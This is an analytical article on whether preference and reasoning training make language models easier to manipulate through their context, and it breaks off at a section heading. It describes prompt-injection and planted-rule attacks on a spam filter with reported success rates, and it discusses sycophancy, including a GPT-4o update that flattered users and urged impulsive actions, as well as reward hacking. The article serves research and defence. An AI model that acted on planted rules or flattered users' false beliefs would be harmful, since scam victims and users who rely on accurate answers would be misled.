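# Whether training on human preferences and on reasoning makes language models easier to mislead through their context

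## How models are trained on human preferences and on reasoning, and how their context can be manipulated

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Training on a large amount of internet text gives it a great deal of knowledge, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages list one question after another. Engineers call a model at this stage a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, calls all later training post-training, the usual term in the field.

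One kind of post-training teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, and another teaches it to reason in steps before it answers. Both have made models far more useful, but some researchers argue that both also make a model easier to mislead through the text it reads.

### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people finding it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one or define one in advance. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three processes: collecting people's judgements, fitting a reward model to them, and training the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

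OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this kind of training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to some 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted probability that a person would prefer one to the other, which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% for an answer that leads by two points. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

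In the last step the language model writes answers to another batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers. That saves a lot of labour, and it also creates a problem, because the reward model is only an approximate copy of people's taste. If training pushes hard enough, the language model will find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the resulting objective in a compact form:

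$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer to it. The language model in training, $\pi_\theta$, assigns probabilities to possible answers, and $\theta$ is the set of internal numbers that training adjusts. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the language model's answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ differ, and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized. *Reinforcement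 Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves it less freedom to increase the reward.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should rest only on a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Sticking to the supplied text is normally desirable, but less so if someone has tampered with it. Also, $r$ stands for predicted approval rather than truth, and the two can differ when people like to hear that they are right.

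Since 2022, developers have also used language models to supply some of the preferences. To build the data for its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, asked another language model to judge each pair of answers four times, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear verdict. People still do some of this work. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic lists preference selection among the jobs it gives to crowd workers.

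### Training on reasoning

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. It began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems, each with its working, before the question they wanted answered. In one problem, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the solution calculates that he bought six balls before adding them to get eleven. The next question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only the final answer, but wrote out the subtraction and addition and got 9 when the example included the working.

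On a standard set of mathematical word problems, this change in the prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. In a control experiment, Wei and colleagues had the model write its reasoning *after* the answer, and the benefit disappeared. So the steps seem to help because the model produces its answer from text that already contains them, and bad steps in the same place should make the answer worse.

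Developers now train models to write out their reasoning instead of relying on the prompt to elicit it. They do this partly by teaching the model to reproduce long worked solutions, most of which come from other models. For questions about long documents, NVIDIA's technical report for an open model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), describes generating eight separate attempts at each question, finding the answer that most of them reach, and keeping the shortest reasoning that leads to it.

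The other part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *DéjàQ* (2026), the RLVR objective has the same form as the one for RLHF, including the penalty, but $r$ is 0 or 1 and comes from an automatic check instead of a reward model. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests.

DeepSeek-AI took this approach to an extreme with R1-Zero, applying RLVR directly to a base model without first training it to imitate anyone's reasoning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning and the answer were in the required places. It did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so an attempt that reached the right answer by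 luck despite a faulty step received the same reward as a sound one. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew much longer, and the model began rechecking its own work without being explicitly taught to.

R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through its reasoning. For the finished R1, DeepSeek-AI added a round of imitation training before the reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that this order has become the dominant approach. Below, "reasoning training" covers both the imitation and the reinforcement learning.

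### Most models get both

Current models usually receive both preference training and reasoning training, in an order that varies by developer. Lambert describes Tülu 3, a fully open model from 2024, which was trained on about a million preference pairs and then had a small round of RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. Nemotron 3 Super had RLVR first and then RLHF. Its relative *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) had RLHF first, then several rounds of reinforcement learning on software and tool-use tasks. The final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used both kinds of reward, but DeepSeek-AI included the preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that using it for longer could lead to reward hacking. In 2026, some developers train a separate specialist model for each skill, then distil the specialists into a single model.

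This makes it hard to tell which stage of training caused a given behavior. If a reasoning model is easier to fool than an ordinary chatbot from the same company, the two probably also differ in their imitation data, their preference data and the length of their training. A clean test compares one model before and after a single stage, which requires access to the intermediate versions. R1-Zero comes close to allowing such a test because it is a base model further trained only with RLVR. Outsiders cannot list the training stages of the leading commercial models because, as Lambert notes, their makers have not released full details.

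### How context can be manipulated

A model's context is the single stream of tokens it processes before and while it generates an answer. It contains instructions, the user's message, documents, the results of tools such as web search, and the model's own earlier text.

An email provider might use a language model as a spam filter, with an instruction to label each message as spam or legitimate. When an email comes in, the provider's software joins it to the instruction and feeds both to the model as a single sequence of tokens. The instruction comes from the provider, but the email could come from anyone. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) attribute models' difficulty in telling authoritative instructions from untrusted material to this design. Developers can put special markers around the email and train the model to disregard commands between them. But the markers are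 tokens too, so they help only to the extent that the model has learned to disregard those commands.

Someone manipulates a model's context by placing a false cue, rule, instruction or piece of reasoning in it to change the model's answer or action. There are four main ways to manipulate the spam filter's context.

In the simplest case, the context misleads a model without any attacker. For example, a user asks about a scam message that demands a small fee for a held parcel, and mentions being sure that it is genuine. A model that calls the message legitimate because the user thinks so is showing sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. In experiments, the researcher plays the mistaken user.

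An injected instruction, by contrast, comes from the scammer, who adds a line to the email telling the model to stop sorting and do something else, such as pass on the contents of the inbox. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives inside a document rather than from the user.

A planted decision rule is subtler than an injected instruction because it contains no order to abandon the task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a scam email with no link that includes what looks like a policy notice that only messages with active links now count as spam. The model continues the task its provider gave it, applies the planted rule, and lets the email through. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from an injected instruction because the label changes even though the task stays the same and no planted text commands a particular label.

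This distinction matters in practice because many defences look for signs that a model has strayed from its task. Liu and colleagues tested several attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and measured how often each made it mislabel emails it had previously labelled correctly. One injection attack succeeded every time against the undefended filter and 64.2% of the time once they added a defensive instruction to the prompt. For planted rules backed by false reasoning, the success rate fell only from 92.7% to 86.9%. Injected instructions are not always easier to stop, though. Another injection attack, which steers the model gradually, succeeded every time against every defence of this type.

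The fourth way is to corrupt a step in the reasoning. The scam email might include an assessment of itself that covers the sender, the wording and the request for money. The assessment's only error is the claim that the sender's address belongs to the delivery company, when the address is one letter off. A model that accepts this reasoning and continues from it also accepts the mistake. The faulty step can also appear in what looks like the model's own earlier text, for instance when a researcher writes the start of the model's chain of thought and lets the model finish it.

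Decision rules and corrupted steps both count as planted reasoning, and attackers can combine them. Liu and colleagues combined false rules with a made-up check of the email against each rule. With the rules alone, the attack succeeded against the undefended spam filter 59.2% of the time, and adding the check raised this to 92.7%.

### Harmful requests are a different problem

Now suppose someone asks the same model to write a convincing scam email. The user openly wants something forbidden and isn't deceiving the model about its task, and the model should refuse. A request like this that is disguised to get past the refusal is usually called a jailbreak.

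When the context has been manipulated, the request itself is fine and the person making it is often the victim. Refusing would not help, so the model has to complete the task correctly. A spam filter, for example, is useless if it refuses to read scams. The safety data for Nemotron 3 Super includes this distinction. In some cases the model should refuse with a brief explanation, and in others it should answer the harmless part of the request and ignore the malicious content around it.

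The two abilities need not go together. A model can learn to refuse by recognising dangerous subjects, but a rule about hyperlinks doesn't look dangerous. A model with no safety training might still be hard to fool about which emails are spam. Yet much of the research measures only how often models comply with harmful requests, and Liu and colleagues observe that work on the weaknesses of reasoning models has concentrated on jailbreaks. Some of those jailbreaks plant false reasoning in the prompt to extract forbidden content, so the categories overlap. In such cases it helps to check whether the researchers counted a forbidden answer or a wrong answer as a success.

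## The claim that this training weakens models, and what would make it a trade-off

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of planted decision rules to the training that makes models useful. They argue that worked reasoning and RLHF improve a model's problem solving, but also often lead it to construct justifications for agreeing with hints in its context, such as a user's apparent opinion or an authoritative-sounding remark. If a user implies that a wrong answer is right, the model may invent reasoning to support that answer, because agreeing looks helpful.

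Liu and colleagues, who published their work in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, call this an "alignment tax". The term usually means a loss of general ability, but here it means a loss of robustness. They make the argument in a few sentences and support it by citing earlier research. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Training on human preferences teaches a model to defer to cues in its context.
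2. Training on reasoning teaches it to rely on text that looks like reasoning.
3. People who want to mislead the model can put both kinds of text into its context.
4. Developers cannot get the gains in helpfulness and reasoning without these weaknesses.

Few would dispute that attackers can supply the text. A scammer decides what goes into a scam email and can include both a false rule and a made-up check that applies it.

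The premise about deference needs qualifying, because people want models to defer to some sources. If the email provider's instructions say that only messages with links count as spam, the filter should apply that rule, but it should give no weight to the same sentence in the body of an incoming email. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) counts planted content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. So preference training does damage only if it makes a model defer more to sources without authority, and not if it just makes the model better at following its provider.

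Liu and colleagues suggest a mechanism that could support the premise about reasoning. A model deciding whether an email is spam often first writes down what it takes to be the signs of spam, then judges the email by them. Planted rules closely resemble this intermediate text, so the model may use them as if it had written them itself. Reasoning training could plausibly strengthen this habit, since it rewards a model for reaching answers through such text. It could also weaken the habit, since a model that rechecks its work, as R1-Zero learned to do, might catch a false rule.

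The word "tax" fits only if the last premise is true. If another round of training could remove the weakness and keep the gains, the weakness would be a defect in current models, and developers wouldn't have to give up robustness to get helpfulness. Liu and colleagues don't argue for this premise. They call for safeguards that monitor a model's reasoning, which would make sense whether or not training could fix the problem.

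### How often planted rules changed the answer

In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three sorting tasks: spotting spam among 1,000 emails, toxic remarks among 1,000 Wikipedia comments, and negative opinions among 2,000 film reviews. They used five open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-3.2-24B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B (the number before the B is the size in billions of parameters). The attack added false rules and supporting reasoning to the email, comment or review, and it again counted as successful if it flipped an answer the model had got right.

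Google's Gemma-3-27B was the most vulnerable overall. Planted rules flipped between 93.7% and 96.1% of its correct answers, depending on the task and the defence in the prompt. The defences were a warning about malicious users, a reminder not to carry out commands in the text, and a repetition of the task after the text. None made a noticeable difference. But on film reviews, the warning alone cut the success rate of one injection attack on the same model from 100% to 1.6%.

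When the researchers kept the false rules but removed the false reasoning, the share of flipped answers fell to between 33.7% and 59.2%. The drop fits the premise that models rely on text that looks like reasoning, but it could also mean only that the model copies a conclusion when it finds one. To test this, the researchers ran another version of the spam task, which included a statement that the email failed the planted rule but left out the final verdict. This version still flipped over 90% of Gemma's correct answers, so the model was drawing the false conclusion itself.

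One of the controls makes the lower figures harder to interpret. Meaningless filler text flipped between 24% and 31% of Gemma's correct answers on the spam task, and doubling its length made little difference. The rules without reasoning flipped 34% to 50% on the same task, so the rules themselves account for only 8 to 25 points, depending on the defence. The filler may also have done more than confuse the model. Random text is a common sign of spam, so it may have made some legitimate emails look suspicious. The full attack flipped 96%, far enough above the filler that most of its effect must come from the content of the planted text.

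Planted rules also got past StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to disregard commands in the data. They succeeded 47% to 59% of the time against StruQ and 15% to 55% of the time against SecAlign. Most injection attacks succeeded much less often, although one that gradually steers the model reached 85% against SecAlign on spam. The researchers give no figures for the same models without these defences, so it is unclear how much protection the training gave. SecAlign is itself a kind of preference training, in which the preferred answer is the one that resists the planted command. The effect of preference training on how a model treats its context therefore depends on which answers the trainers prefer.

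The planted rules changed how the model carried out its task without making it lose track of the task. The researchers tested this by adding small extra instructions to the spam filter's prompt, such as opening with a greeting or answering in a fixed data format. Gemma-3-27B followed three of the four instructions every time without an attack and 98% of the time with the planted rules. It followed the fourth, to report any clues about the sender, in 69% of cases without an attack and 76% with the planted rules. Under the injection attacks, it followed each of the four less than half the time. The planted rules did leave a trace inside the model, where a measure of how much attention goes to the original instruction fell on all three tasks, though by less than under injection.

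The other models varied a good deal. The researchers also used the five models to write the planted text, and for every model, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time with at least one combination of task and attacking model. But GPT-OSS-20B had unusually low rates on toxic comments, and Qwen3-30B on film reviews. These differences have no obvious relation to reasoning training. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model from OpenAI, while Gemma-3-27B, which did worst, is an ordinary chat model. The two differ in so many other respects that this is only weak evidence against the argument.

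### What the experiment leaves untested

The result that comes closest to supporting a trade-off is a correlation found by Liu and colleagues. Across 15 combinations of five models and three tasks, higher clean accuracy went with a higher attack success rate (r = 0.616, p = 0.014). Differences in accuracy account for about 38% of the variation in attack success (r²).

This correlation mixes differences between models with differences between tasks. Suppose all five models find one task easy, and it is also easy to manipulate because a short rule can settle it. Suppose another task is hard for all of them and hard to manipulate. A positive correlation would then appear even if greater accuracy never made a model easier to manipulate. The 15 points are also not independent, since each model appears three times and each task five times, so the result is probably less certain than the p-value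 suggests.

The researchers attribute the correlation to the tasks. They suggest that a model can score well on an easy task by relying on shortcuts, such as surface features that usually go with spam. The planted rule then only has to replace one shortcut with another, rather than override real understanding. If they are right, the correlation comes from how the tasks can be solved, and RLHF and reasoning training aren't needed to explain it.

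The experiment does not isolate the effect of training, because it compares no model before and after RLHF or reasoning training and includes no base model. A base model might be just as easy to fool, since it has only learned to continue whatever text it is given. In that case, later training would have failed to remove an existing weakness rather than caused it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that changes in preference training or in the supervision of reasoning could substantially alter their results. They also warn that the results may not apply to agents, which use tools over many steps.

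Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon have since tested planted rules on agents built from five larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In one case, the agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of \$899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that adds \$175 for repairs. Across 90 such cases, planted rules succeeded 21.2% of the time on average, compared with 15.0% for text that simply demanded the wrong outcome. With a defence that detects and removes planted text, the rates were 5.4% and 2.4%. So false rules also seem more effective than plain demands against agents, although both succeeded far less often than the attacks on Gemma-3-27B. One likely reason for the lower rates is that the user's request in each case names the source that settles the question, which gives the agent firm grounds for rejecting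 an invented rule. This experiment also did not compare a model before and after training.

### Side effects, trade-offs and unavoidable trade-offs

The claim that training weakens models can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest version of the claim is that RLHF or reasoning training, as developers now do it, makes a model easier to mislead. That would be a side effect. It could occur even if the weakness is unconnected to the gains and a small change to the training would remove it.

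The best way to establish whether training has a side effect is to test checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in one training run. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, did something like this with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints. They added irrelevant text, such as a string of invented words, before each of 500 multiple-choice questions and measured how much it changed the probability of the correct option, in either direction.

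Fine-tuning on example answers barely changed Olmo's accuracy but made its answers much less stable. The next stage, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It raised accuracy and made the answers even less stable. The same researchers found that accuracy rose from 58.5% in the base version of Google's Gemma 4 12B to 78.5% in the finished version, while the average movement grew from 6.7 to 8.4 points. In the worst-affected tenth of questions, the average loss grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

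This is direct evidence that preference training can make models less stable. What it shows about manipulation is less clear, because invented words contain no cue to defer to and no reasoning to trust. A model could become more easily disturbed by noise and also better at rejecting false rules. But the design is the right one, and someone could repeat it with planted rules in place of the invented words.

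Even a comparison of checkpoints can only show which stage of training caused a change. The preference stage adds new prompts and more training as well as people's preferences, and any of these might be the cause. To separate them, researchers need matched models that start from the same checkpoint, train on the same prompts for the same number of steps, and differ only in what the training rewards.

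Comparisons without such matching are common and hard to interpret. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) compared reasoning models with other models on tasks in which tools returned noisy results. The reasoning models were less robust in most of the scenarios, and in their written reasoning they invented explanations that made the noise seem sensible. This is what we would expect if the argument about reasoning were right, but other differences in training could also explain the gap. *AgentNoiseBench* concludes only that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related.

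A stronger claim is that present methods involve a trade-off, meaning that every known way of getting the gains also brings the weakness. A single training run can't establish this. Researchers would have to train models in many different ways and plot each model's ability against its robustness. They could then set aside any model that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining models form a frontier. If the frontier slopes downwards, more ability comes with less robustness under the methods tried so far. A new method that beats the frontier on both measures would show that the trade-off was a limitation of the old methods.

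One simple way to draw part of such a curve is to vary $\beta$, the strength of the penalty in RLHF, which would produce a series of models from lightly to heavily optimised. The curve would still describe only one method, and a different reward model or set of prompts might produce a better one.

The Olmo experiments include a small trade-off frontier, although it comes from an earlier stage than preference or reasoning training. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang compared three models trained from the same checkpoint on different mixtures of data.

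| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Average movement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting checkpoint | 25.4 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | 43.1 | 5.2 |
| Questions and answers | 44.9 | 6.5 |
| Balanced final mixture | 47.4 | 6.9 |

Among the three trained models, higher accuracy comes with less stability, but the size of the loss varies greatly. The mathematics, code and reasoning data added nearly 18 points of accuracy with 0.2 points of extra movement, while the remaining 4.3 points of accuracy came with another 1.7. Someone who had tried only the question-and-answer data would have got quite a wrong idea of how much stability a model has to lose to become more accurate. The mixture with the most reasoning reduced stability the least, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument.

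The strongest claim is that the trade-off is unavoidable, meaning that no training method, existing or future, could produce the gains without the weakness. Establishing this takes a proof. Experiments can make it more or less plausible, but a failure to find a better method might only mean that nobody has tried the right one.

### What the existing proofs cover

Such proofs exist in research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny, deliberate changes to it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that, in a simple setting, accuracy on ordinary inputs conflicts with robustness to such changes.

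Suppose a spam filter can use both the sender's address and the wording of an email. The address gives the right answer for 90% of emails, and scammers cannot change it. The wording gives the right answer for 99%, but scammers can rewrite it as they like. A filter that uses only the address scores 90% whatever the scammers do. To score higher, a filter has to rely on the wording over the address in some cases, and scammers can then choose wording that misleads it. Better training cannot avoid this trade-off, because the extra accuracy comes entirely from information that scammers control.

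To prove the same thing about language models, someone would have to show that the gains from RLHF or reasoning training also come from information that attackers control and a model cannot check. Nobody has done this. Several recent proofs that prompt injection cannot be completely prevented are easily mistaken for such a proof.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, come closest to proving a trade-off. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have invented it. If the agent cannot check, the two cases look identical to it, so it must pay the refund with the same probability, $p$, in both. It wrongly withholds a genuine refund with probability $1-p$ and wrongly pays a fraudulent one with probability $p$. These probabilities add up to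 1, so the agent can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

RLHF would create this trade-off if it made agents more willing to act on unverified claims. It would then raise $p$, making the agent more helpful to honest people and more useful to fraudsters. But training might also teach an agent to check a claim by ringing the head of department. The agent could then tell the two worlds apart, and both kinds of mistake could become rarer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that their theorem does not establish that indistinguishable worlds always exist, since this depends on what the agent can verify. The spam example doesn't seem to involve indistinguishable worlds. Email providers do not announce policy changes in the body of incoming scam messages, so a filter has all the information it needs to reject the planted rule.

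Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a language model turns trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal representation. They ask how well anyone could tell from such a representation where the text came from. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

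$$P_e^{\star}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\mathrm{TV}\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the representations of trusted and untrusted text are. It is 0 when the two sets of representations have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap at all. A distance of 0.9 would mean that even a perfect judge gets 5% of cases wrong. At the model's input there is always some overlap, because the word "the" has the same representation whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where the surrounding text has altered the representations, the researchers assume some overlap and do not prove it.

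From this and two further steps they conclude that perfect protection is impossible without a barrier that keeps untrusted text away from decisions such as which tools to use. This conclusion applies equally to base models and models trained with RLHF, so it cannot show that RLHF makes models easier to mislead. It also covers only failures in which a model's decision changes although the meaning of the untrusted text does not, for instance because someone has encoded a request in an unusual way. A false rule about links changes the meaning of the email, so the theorem does not cover it.

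Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that no filter that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can make every output safe while also treating similar prompts similarly and preserving the model's usefulness. They note that the result does not rule out a solution through training. The trade-off would be unavoidable only if training could not solve the problem either.

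These results give good reason to expect that some weakness will remain in any model that reads untrusted text. They don't show whether a model that is more helpful or better at reasoning must have more of this weakness.

### How the choice of measure can reverse the result

Even with ideal checkpoints, two common measures of robustness can point in opposite directions. Suppose that a training stage raises a model's clean accuracy from 80% to 95%, and its accuracy under manipulation from 60% to 65%. Suppose also that the manipulation never turns a wrong answer into a right one. For every 100 questions, the numbers look like this:

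| | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Right without manipulation | 80 | 95 |
| Right under manipulation | 60 | 65 |
| Right at first, then flipped | 20 | 30 |
| Share of right answers flipped | 25% | about 32% |

The model has become more accurate under manipulation, but also easier to mislead when measured by its attack success rate, as Liu and colleagues count it.

A decomposition that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) developed for image classifiers, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, shows how this happens. It splits the errors a classifier makes under attack into those it makes anyway and those the attack adds. In the example, the errors the model makes anyway fall from 20 to 5, while those the manipulation adds rise from 20 to 30. Total errors under manipulation therefore fall from 40 to 35 even though the model has become less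 robust, because its gain in ability is larger.

The right measure depends on the question. A company that expects constant attacks should choose the later of the two versions, because it gets more answers right under attack. Flipped answers are the better measure of whether training makes models more likely to accept false cues.

*Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025), which tested models on planted reasoning, found that more accurate models were also more robust. *Reasoning Hijacking* found that attacks succeeded more often on more accurate models. These findings seem to conflict, but the 2025 paper measured accuracy after the attack. A model that resists the attack keeps more of its correct answers, so some of the correlation between accuracy and robustness comes from the measure itself. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring accuracy before the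 attack.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates have problems of this sort. In their medical analogy, nobody would call a new treatment better because more patients survive two years with it than survive three years with the old one. Two success rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate, and if each rate measures its quantity validly. The 94% to 96% for Gemma-3-27B and the 21% for Amazon's agents fail the first condition. The Gemma figure is a share of the answers the model had got right, the Amazon figure is a share of all attacked runs, and the tasks and attacks also differ. The gap between them therefore can't show that newer models have become more robust.

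The worked example also made the doubtful assumption that manipulation never corrects a mistake. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang gave GPT-5.4 irrelevant text before questions from a difficult general test, its overall accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. But accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26 points on average, and improvements on other questions hid much of this drop. If, before the training stage, 5 of the 60 answers that were right under manipulation had been wrong without manipulation, then 25 of the original 80 right answers must have flipped, or 31%. That is close to the 32% after training, so the apparent loss of robustness nearly disappears. Researchers can avoid this error by tracking each question separately instead of subtracting one total from another.

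Even if every flip is counted correctly, the overall flip rate doesn't show whether training made the model easier to mislead about what it already knew. The later version answers 15 questions that the earlier one got wrong, and it may have only a weak grasp of them. If the manipulation still flips 20 of the original 80 answers and also flips 10 of the 15 new ones, that makes 30 flips out of 95, the same 32%, although the model is no easier to mislead about what it already knew. If it flips 28 of the old answers and only 2 of the new ones, the rate is again 32%, but the training has done real harm. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to compare the versions on the questions that both answer correctly when nobody has tampered with the context.

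## Whether training on human preferences makes models defer to what the prompt says

Researchers have disagreed about the origin of sycophancy from the start. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues described a user with particular political, philosophical or scientific views to a range of models, then asked each model which side of a question it took. Large models tended to take the user's side. Other researchers have since cited this as a side effect of alignment training, though Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that Perez and colleagues saw the same tendency in large base models, and that RLHF neither added to it nor removed it. But in 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

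The case against preference training rests mainly on the preferences themselves. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that matching the user's beliefs made an answer more likely to be preferred even after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. RLHF can amplify this preference. But raters also like accurate answers, so it doesn't follow that training makes models more sycophantic overall.

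### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

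OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had made other changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. This supports the idea that people's approval pushes a model towards agreement. It also implies that other parts of the reward were pushing the opposite way, so the result depends on the mixture. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

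Users' approval also influenced the decision to launch. People in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reaction.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when RLHF should make a model more sycophantic. They start with a fixed reward model and ask what the RLHF objective does to the probabilities of different answers. If the language model is flexible enough and training finds the best solution, the objective has an exact answer:

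$$\pi_s(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{Z_s(x)},\qquad s=\frac{1}{\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight, $e^{s\,r(x,y)}$, that grows with its reward. Dividing by $Z_s(x)$, the average weight under the reference model, makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The number $s$ is the strength of optimisation. It is large when $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, is small. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter $\beta$ for the strength itself.)

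Now let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. After training, the average of $A$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A\,e^{sr}]/Z_s$. Subtracting the average before training gives the change in how often the model agrees:

$$\Pr_{s}(A=1)-\Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(A,\;e^{s\,r}\big)}{Z_s}$$

The covariance on the right is positive when, among the answers the model would have given to a prompt before training, the agreeing ones carry more weight on average than the corrections. In that case, training makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt.

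With only two kinds of answer, the formula becomes easier to use. Call the original probability of agreement $p$, the average weight of agreeing answers $m_1$ and the average weight of corrections $m_0$. Then

$$\text{change in agreement}=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

which is the same as multiplying the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time with the user who is sure that a scam message about a held parcel is genuine, and agreement always earns one more unit of reward than correction. At strength 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to $0.25\times e\approx 0.68$, a probability of about 40%. The table compares this with a model that starts out much more confident that the message is a scam.

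| Strength of optimisation | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% |

At moderate strength, the model that was sure of its answer barely changes, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is small when a model almost never agrees, and the reward has few agreeing answers to promote. RLHF should therefore do the most harm on questions where the model was already undecided. But strong enough optimisation makes even a confident model agree, as the last row shows.

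Comparing the average reward of the two kinds of answer can reveal the problem when optimisation is weak, but can fail when it is strong. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 5% score 3. The average agreeing answer then scores slightly less than a correction, and very weak optimisation makes agreement a little rarer. At strength 1, however, the few high-scoring answers dominate the average weight, and agreement rises from 20% to about 31%. A reward model that usually scores honest answers higher can therefore still make a model more sycophantic if it greatly overrates a few false ones.

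### When raters' preferences favour agreement

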